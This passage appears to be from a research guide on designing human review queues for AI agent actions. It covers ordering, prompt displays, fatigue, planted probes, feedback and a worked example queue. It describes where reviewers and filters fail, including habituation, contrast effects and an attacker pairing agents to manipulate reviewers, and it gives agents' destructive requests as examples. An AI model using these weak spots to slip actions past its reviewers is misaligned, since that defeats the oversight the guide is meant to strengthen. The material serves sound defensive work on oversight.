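If people review only high-stakes actions, they can spend far more than 20 seconds on each. They could open the script behind a command, try it on a copy of the database or ask the person who runs the system. They could also be stricter. In the earlier calculation, when a miss was 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff stopped 98% of dangerous actions but also 56% of harmless ones. Programmers could tolerate that false alarm rate for a few production changes a week, but not for every command.

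The filter's risk score shouldn't be the only way to choose these actions, because the person would then never see the dangers the filter misses. Rules based on the text of a command can fail in the same way. A rule that requires approval for any command containing "delete table" would have missed `make migrate`. It is safer to keep the password for the live database away from the agent, so that the agent has to ask a person for access before any command can change the data.

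## How should the remaining queue be ordered, paced and tested?

Once a filter has removed the routine actions, an organisation must decide how to order the rest, how fast to review them, how each prompt should look and how to check the reviewers. Most of these choices apply only to dedicated reviewers and audits, because a programmer's prompts arrive as the agent works. Researchers have tested very few of them on agent approval, so the evidence comes mainly from other tasks. The examples below use a company whose agents send 2,000 actions a day, two of them dangerous, to four reviewers.

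### Random order or one task at a time

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each person the items in a different random order to limit the effect of one item on the next. Each person's judgement still shifts with the previous item, but the shifts differ between people and tend to cancel out when averaged. Shuffling takes almost no effort in an audit, but its benefit is limited because most agent actions get only one verdict, so there is nothing to average.

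Random order also makes the queue harder to manipulate. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could lower a translation system's scores by always placing its output after a bad translation. An attacker who controlled two agents might similarly have one make a shocking request just before the other made a mildly harmful one.

In a live queue, the software can shuffle only the requests that are waiting, and shuffling them will make some agents wait longer. It also has to keep each agent's steps in order, since later steps may depend on earlier ones.

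Shuffling the queue makes it harder for reviewers to keep the context they need. Grouping one agent's requests helps them follow the work, but one request can then affect how they judge the next. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people supervise three agent tasks at once, one participant said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

Reviewers may not need to remember an agent's earlier steps if the prompt shows them. Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt:

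| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to explain the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw the instruction and the history approved far fewer harmful requests than people who saw only a short description, but they took at least twice as long. Linking the facts may have helped further, although that difference could be due to chance. A queue with either display could mix agents and still give reviewers enough context. But when the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display.

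Separating similar items may weaken their effect on each other. When people rated headlines for several emotions, Mathur and colleagues found no reliable link between successive ratings of the same emotion. They suggest the six other ratings in between may be the reason, though the data set was also small.

A reasonable compromise is to group requests by task and shuffle the tasks. The reviewer then sees requests that involve the same files or data one after another. Within a task, one request should have some influence on how the reviewer judges the next, because both are evidence about the same agent.

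A company could also bundle related actions into a single decision that still shows each one, as a system called IsolateGPT does, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This reduces the number of prompts, but a reviewer who expects no danger may stop reading before the end of a long bundle.

### A separate channel for flagrant requests

A company could send flagrant requests, such as wiping a customer database, to an incident team. Ordinary reviewers would then never see a branch deletion straight after something much worse, when it might seem mild by comparison. The evidence for this contrast effect is mixed and comes from judgements of crimes and other wrongs. Using a separate team would also prevent the opposite error, in which a shocked reviewer refuses harmless requests from unrelated agents. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

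The main drawback of sending flagrant requests to an incident team is that ordinary reviewers lose evidence about the agents that made them. A reviewer who doesn't know about a flagrant request may go on approving the same agent's other requests. The software can avoid this by pausing the agent and moving all its waiting requests to the incident team, which can then review them together. Other agents' requests are unaffected.

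### Written examples on the screen

A few fixed examples beside each prompt could give reviewers a standard that doesn't depend on what they have just seen. For instance, deleting a colleague's only copy of a file could be labelled serious, and clearing files that the next build will recreate could be labelled not serious. Under range-frequency theory, the examples would help only if reviewers included them in the range of actions they use for comparison. They may not be enough. In the Pennsylvania sentencing study, judges had written guidelines and a gravity score for every offence, yet the cases they started with still affected their sentences for months.

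The company's experts would also have to agree on the examples. The simulated reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately about the risk of 125 actions, with a kappa of 0.52. The best examples are probably actions that experts agree on after discussion. Even good examples can mislead reviewers who assume that anything not on the list is safe.

Asking reviewers to write their own rules may make them less strict. In another part of Yan's study, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked for approval, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. The study can't show why,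 but it gives reason not to assume that a written standard will make people stricter.

### Session length, rotation and pace

Short sessions are meant to limit fatigue and wandering attention. Laboratory research supports them, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement and only four in real work settings. Of those four, a wartime radar study found a decline, a breast-screening study found a small one, and studies of radar operators and baggage screeners found no general decline.

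The drop in detection over a batch can be very small. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* covers about three million readings of breast X-rays. It estimates that readers caught 88.7% of cancers at the tenth position in a batch and 87.7% at the sixtieth.

People can raise more false alarms after a break. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people. The recall rate was 2.3% higher for the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than for the next ten. In the later English study, readers recalled more women after a break but found no more cancers.

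Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting screening experts choose the length of their sessions and protecting them from interruptions, but caution against assuming the same holds for other tasks. A company could start by letting reviewers choose when to take breaks, with sessions limited to an hour, then check whether detection falls. Reviewers should rotate to other work between tasks, since those who leave halfway through a task lose track of it.

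Pace may matter more than session length, because airport screeners' hit rates fell over time mainly when bags came quickly. At 33 seconds each, 2,000 actions take about 18 hours to review, or about 4.6 hours for each of the four reviewers. Reviewing them with the short description would take about half as long, so the better display roughly doubles the staff time.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limits on how many reviews each person does at each level of risk. If requests wait too long, the company can add reviewers or pause low-priority agents. Otherwise, a growing queue pressures reviewers to speed up.

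### Prompts that change with risk

Changing the prompt's appearance can counter habituation. In the three-week phone experiment described earlier, people at first rejected 87% of apps that asked for risky permissions. By the end, people whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%, and those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%.

Dangerous prompts should also look different from routine ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that habituation to ordinary notifications may carry over to security warnings. A reviewer who has clicked through hundreds of harmless prompts may therefore pay little attention to the first dangerous one if it looks the same.

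The phone experiment varied the warnings' appearance at random, so it doesn't show what happens when appearance depends on risk. Reviewers might learn to trust any prompt in the ordinary format, including a `make migrate` that the filter has wrongly scored as low-risk. It is safer to base the format on what an action can affect, such as data with no other copy or a recipient outside the company, than on the filter's risk score.

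For an irreversible deletion, the prompt could require the reviewer to type the name of the item. This would interrupt the habit of clicking "yes" and draw attention to the name. Typing takes a few more seconds, and it could also become a habit if many prompts required it.

### A second reviewer with a different order

The largest test of having two people review the same items in different orders found no benefit. In *Effect of using the same vs different order for second readings*, pairs of readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Changing the order is meant to keep both reviewers from being tired or misled on the same items, but detection did not fall during a batch in that trial, so there was little for a different order to correct.

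If a company already pays for two reviewers, it is still worth showing them the actions in different orders, because this costs little. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second is probably more important, because someone who can see that a colleague approved an action may look less carefully. Only 16 of the trial's 46 centres had software designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second.

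Reviewing all 2,000 actions twice would add 18 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the 100 highest-stakes actions twice would add about 55 minutes. The first reviewer could also have a "refer" button for doubtful requests, so they don't have to approve or refuse something they don't understand.

### How many probes to plant

Probe items can measure how well reviewers detect danger. Suppose the company plants ten a day among its 2,000 actions:

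prevalence = (2 real dangers + 10 probes) / 2,010 actions = 0.6%

Without the probes it would be 0.1%. The ten probes together take about six minutes a day to review. The software must ensure that approving a probe has no effect.

In 20 working days, the team would see 200 probes. If it caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Measuring individuals takes longer, because each of the four reviewers sees only two or three probes a day. A reviewer would need 40 working days to see 100 probes, the number that gave a first indication of an airport screener's skill. Seeing the 214 needed for decisions about individual screeners would take 86 working days, or about four months.

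Ten probes a day probably won't improve detection. In one experiment on rare targets, people seemed to rely on their last two or three dozen trials. At a prevalence of 0.6%, 84% of runs of 30 actions contain no danger, so reviewers would usually have no recent example to make them more alert. In the laboratory experiments where probes raised detection, the probes brought the prevalence to 25% or more. To reach 25%, this company would need 664 probes a day, which would take six hours to review.

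Yan's study suggests that even a much higher prevalence of excessive actions may not help people catch them. In one group, a model handled eight of the assistant's 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for people to judge. Excessive actions therefore made up 70% of what this group judged, compared with 39% for a second group that judged every action. If the low-prevalence effect held, the first group should have approved a smaller share of the excessive actions, but it approved 46%, against 40% in the second group. The difference could be due to chance, and the first group may have trusted the model's screening.

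### Making probes varied and hard to spot

In the laboratory, probes mainly helped people spot the kind of target the probes contained. A company's probes should therefore include deletions, leaks, exposed passwords, changes to access rights and harmful combinations of ordinary steps. If a company plants only deletions, it also won't learn whether its reviewers can spot leaks. Some probes should be borderline, because reviewers who catch obvious dangers may still miss mild ones.

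*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near misses, which are real actions that almost caused harm. It recommends first establishing the right verdict on each case by having people judge it with plenty of time and information. The company can then compare that verdict with what reviewers decide under a normal workload.

To check whether reviewers recognise probes by their flaws, the company can use the same method to plant harmless requests that look alarming. If reviewers refuse these more often than similar real requests, they may be spotting planted requests rather than judging danger. The share of these harmless requests that reviewers refuse also gives a false alarm rate.

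Repetition also makes probes easier to recognise. At two or three a day, a reviewer sees about 625 in a working year, so they would see each probe in a library of 200 about three times. Changing the names and details helps, but reviewers may describe memorable probes to one another.

Some probes should enter before the filter, to test the software and the reviewers together. If the filter sends 83% of dangerous actions to reviewers and they stop 60% of those, the whole system stops about half. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the filter and the reviewers. It adds that no comparable test of the human reviewers has been run or made public.

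### When to give feedback

In ordinary work, reviewers hear about their false alarms but seldom about their misses, which should make them more reluctant to refuse actions. Feedback on probes could correct this, although there is only weak laboratory evidence that such feedback adds to the benefit of probes. Nobody seems to have tested how often reviewers of agent actions should get feedback.

Immediate feedback on probes, as at airports, lets reviewers learn from a mistake right after making it. But a reviewer who is told that a request wasn't a probe could dismiss it even if it's a real attack. A report at the end of each session would avoid this. It should show both missed probes and harmless requests that the reviewer refused, so that it doesn't bias them towards refusing or approving. Refusals of real requests still need prompt investigation.

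Reviewers should receive scores much less often than examples. A week includes only 12 or 13 probes, so a reviewer who catches 60% of probes in the long run could easily score anywhere from 33% to 87% in a given week. Weekly scores would mostly reflect luck. A score every two months would be based on about 100 probes.

### Testing whether one request affects the next

A company can test whether contrast affects its own reviewers by having its software plant borderline requests and choose at random whether the request just before each one is benign or flagrant. Fewer refusals of the borderline requests after flagrant requests than after benign ones would suggest contrast, and more would suggest alertness.

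Each borderline request and the one before it should come from unrelated agents, and reviewers must decide on both without feedback in between. The same borderline requests should appear equally often after each kind of preceding request, and every reviewer should see both kinds. Some of the borderline requests should be harmless, so that analysts can tell a change in reviewers' sensitivity from a change in their criterion.

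The number of borderline requests needed in each arm, n, depends on the two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic's testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands, so 14% is a possible starting point. To distinguish it from 19%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1539) / 0.0025 = 860

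The company would therefore need 1,720 borderline requests in total. At ten a day, each preceded by a planted request, the test would take about eight months. Five companies that pooled their results could finish in seven weeks. Detecting a difference half as large, between 14% and 16.5%, would take about 3,240 requests in each arm.

Comparing short sessions with long ones takes more data, because the company has to assign whole sessions at random and decisions within a session tend to be alike. If each session contains m planted items whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if the outcomes were independent. In the breast-screening trial, the planners expected a correlation of only 0.002 within batches of about 40 women and added 9% to the sample. With 40 planted items per session and a correlation of 0.05, the company would need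 a sample almost three times as large.

The predecessor test shows flagrant requests to ordinary reviewers, and a separate channel is meant to keep those requests away from them. It therefore makes sense to run the test before setting up the channel, and to use the result to decide whether the channel is worth having.

### Proposals from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi propose a broader set of measures in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They draw on research into automation but don't test the measures on people approving agent actions.

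Some of the proposals would make reviewers think before they decide. A reviewer might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does your approval rest on?" The agent would have to wait for explicit verification before taking consequential steps. These measures take time, and according to the paper, there is early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

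Other proposals would monitor the reviewers. Warning signs would include faster reviews with no change in the approval rate, fewer disagreements with the agent over time and fewer requests for information when the stakes rise. A reviewer who misses probes, which the paper calls canaries, could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

However, speed could be a misleading sign. The English breast-screening readers worked faster as their sessions went on and found just as many cancers, so an alarm based on speed would have gone off even though detection had not fallen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People who are given a target may work to meet it and neglect the danger it was meant to track.

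Proposals for organising the work include enforced breaks, rotation and sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several people. Reviewers would also regularly do the underlying work without AI, to keep up the skills they need to judge it. Nobody would be allowed to approve an action they benefit from. That rule would remove a programmer's incentive to approve quickly, but also exclude the person who knows best what they asked for. Showing the dedicated reviewer the original instruction can recover some of that knowledge.

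Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also propose training people to notice when their attention is flagging. But knowing about risk may not be enough. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers in safety-critical work reported approving more without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

### A specimen queue

The company with four reviewers could start with these settings and adjust the numbers as its own results come in.

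| Part of the queue | Setting |
|---|---|
| Volume | 2,000 actions a day after filtering, about 500 for each reviewer |
| Order | Requests from one task together, in the order the agent made them; tasks in random order |
| Flagrant requests | Software blocks the request, pauses the agent and sends the whole task to an incident team |
| Display | The user's instruction, the exact action, its effect, the linked history and four fixed examples of severity |
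| Actions that nobody can undo | A different layout; the reviewer types the name of what the agent will delete |
| Messages leaving the company | A different layout; the reviewer confirms the recipient and the contents |
| Answers | Approve, refuse or refer |
| Second review | The 100 actions with the highest stakes, in a different order, with the first verdict hidden |
| Pace | No quota; breaks when the reviewer chooses, and at least once an hour |
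| Planted items | Ten probes and ten harmless requests that look alarming, spread over the day |
| Feedback | Individual mistakes at the end of each session; scores every two months |

Here is a short stretch of Ana's morning. She doesn't see the last column.

| Task | Request | Layout | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct invoice dates | Upload changes to `due-date` | Standard | Harmless |
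| Correct invoice dates | Delete `due-date-old` and `tax-rounding` from the server | Type both names | Real danger |
| Update product photos | Replace 40 photos on the test site | Standard | Harmless |
| Update product photos | Delete the 40 old photos | Type the folder's name | Harmless; the photos are also in the archive |
| Answer suppliers | Send an order summary to an approved supplier | Confirm recipient and contents | Probe; the attachment includes customers' home addresses |
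| Prepare sales report | Send the report to the finance team | Standard | Harmless |
| Tidy the test server | Delete the folder `customers-copy` | Type the folder's name | Planted but harmless; the folder holds invented test data |
| Correct delivery times | Update two tables in the test database | Standard | Harmless |

This stretch is unusually eventful. More than nine in ten runs of eight requests would contain no real danger and no planted item.

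For the second request, the display shows that the agent created `due-date-old`, but that another programmer wrote `tax-rounding`, which has no other copy. If Ana refuses, the agent receives her reason and can ask to delete only its own branch. She then sees the new request with the refusal in its history. If she approves the supplier's email, nothing leaves the company, and the missed addresses appear in her report at the end of the session.

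Earlier that morning, a stock-control agent asked to wipe the customer database. Ana never saw that request, and the agent's other requests left her queue when the software sent the whole task to the incident team.
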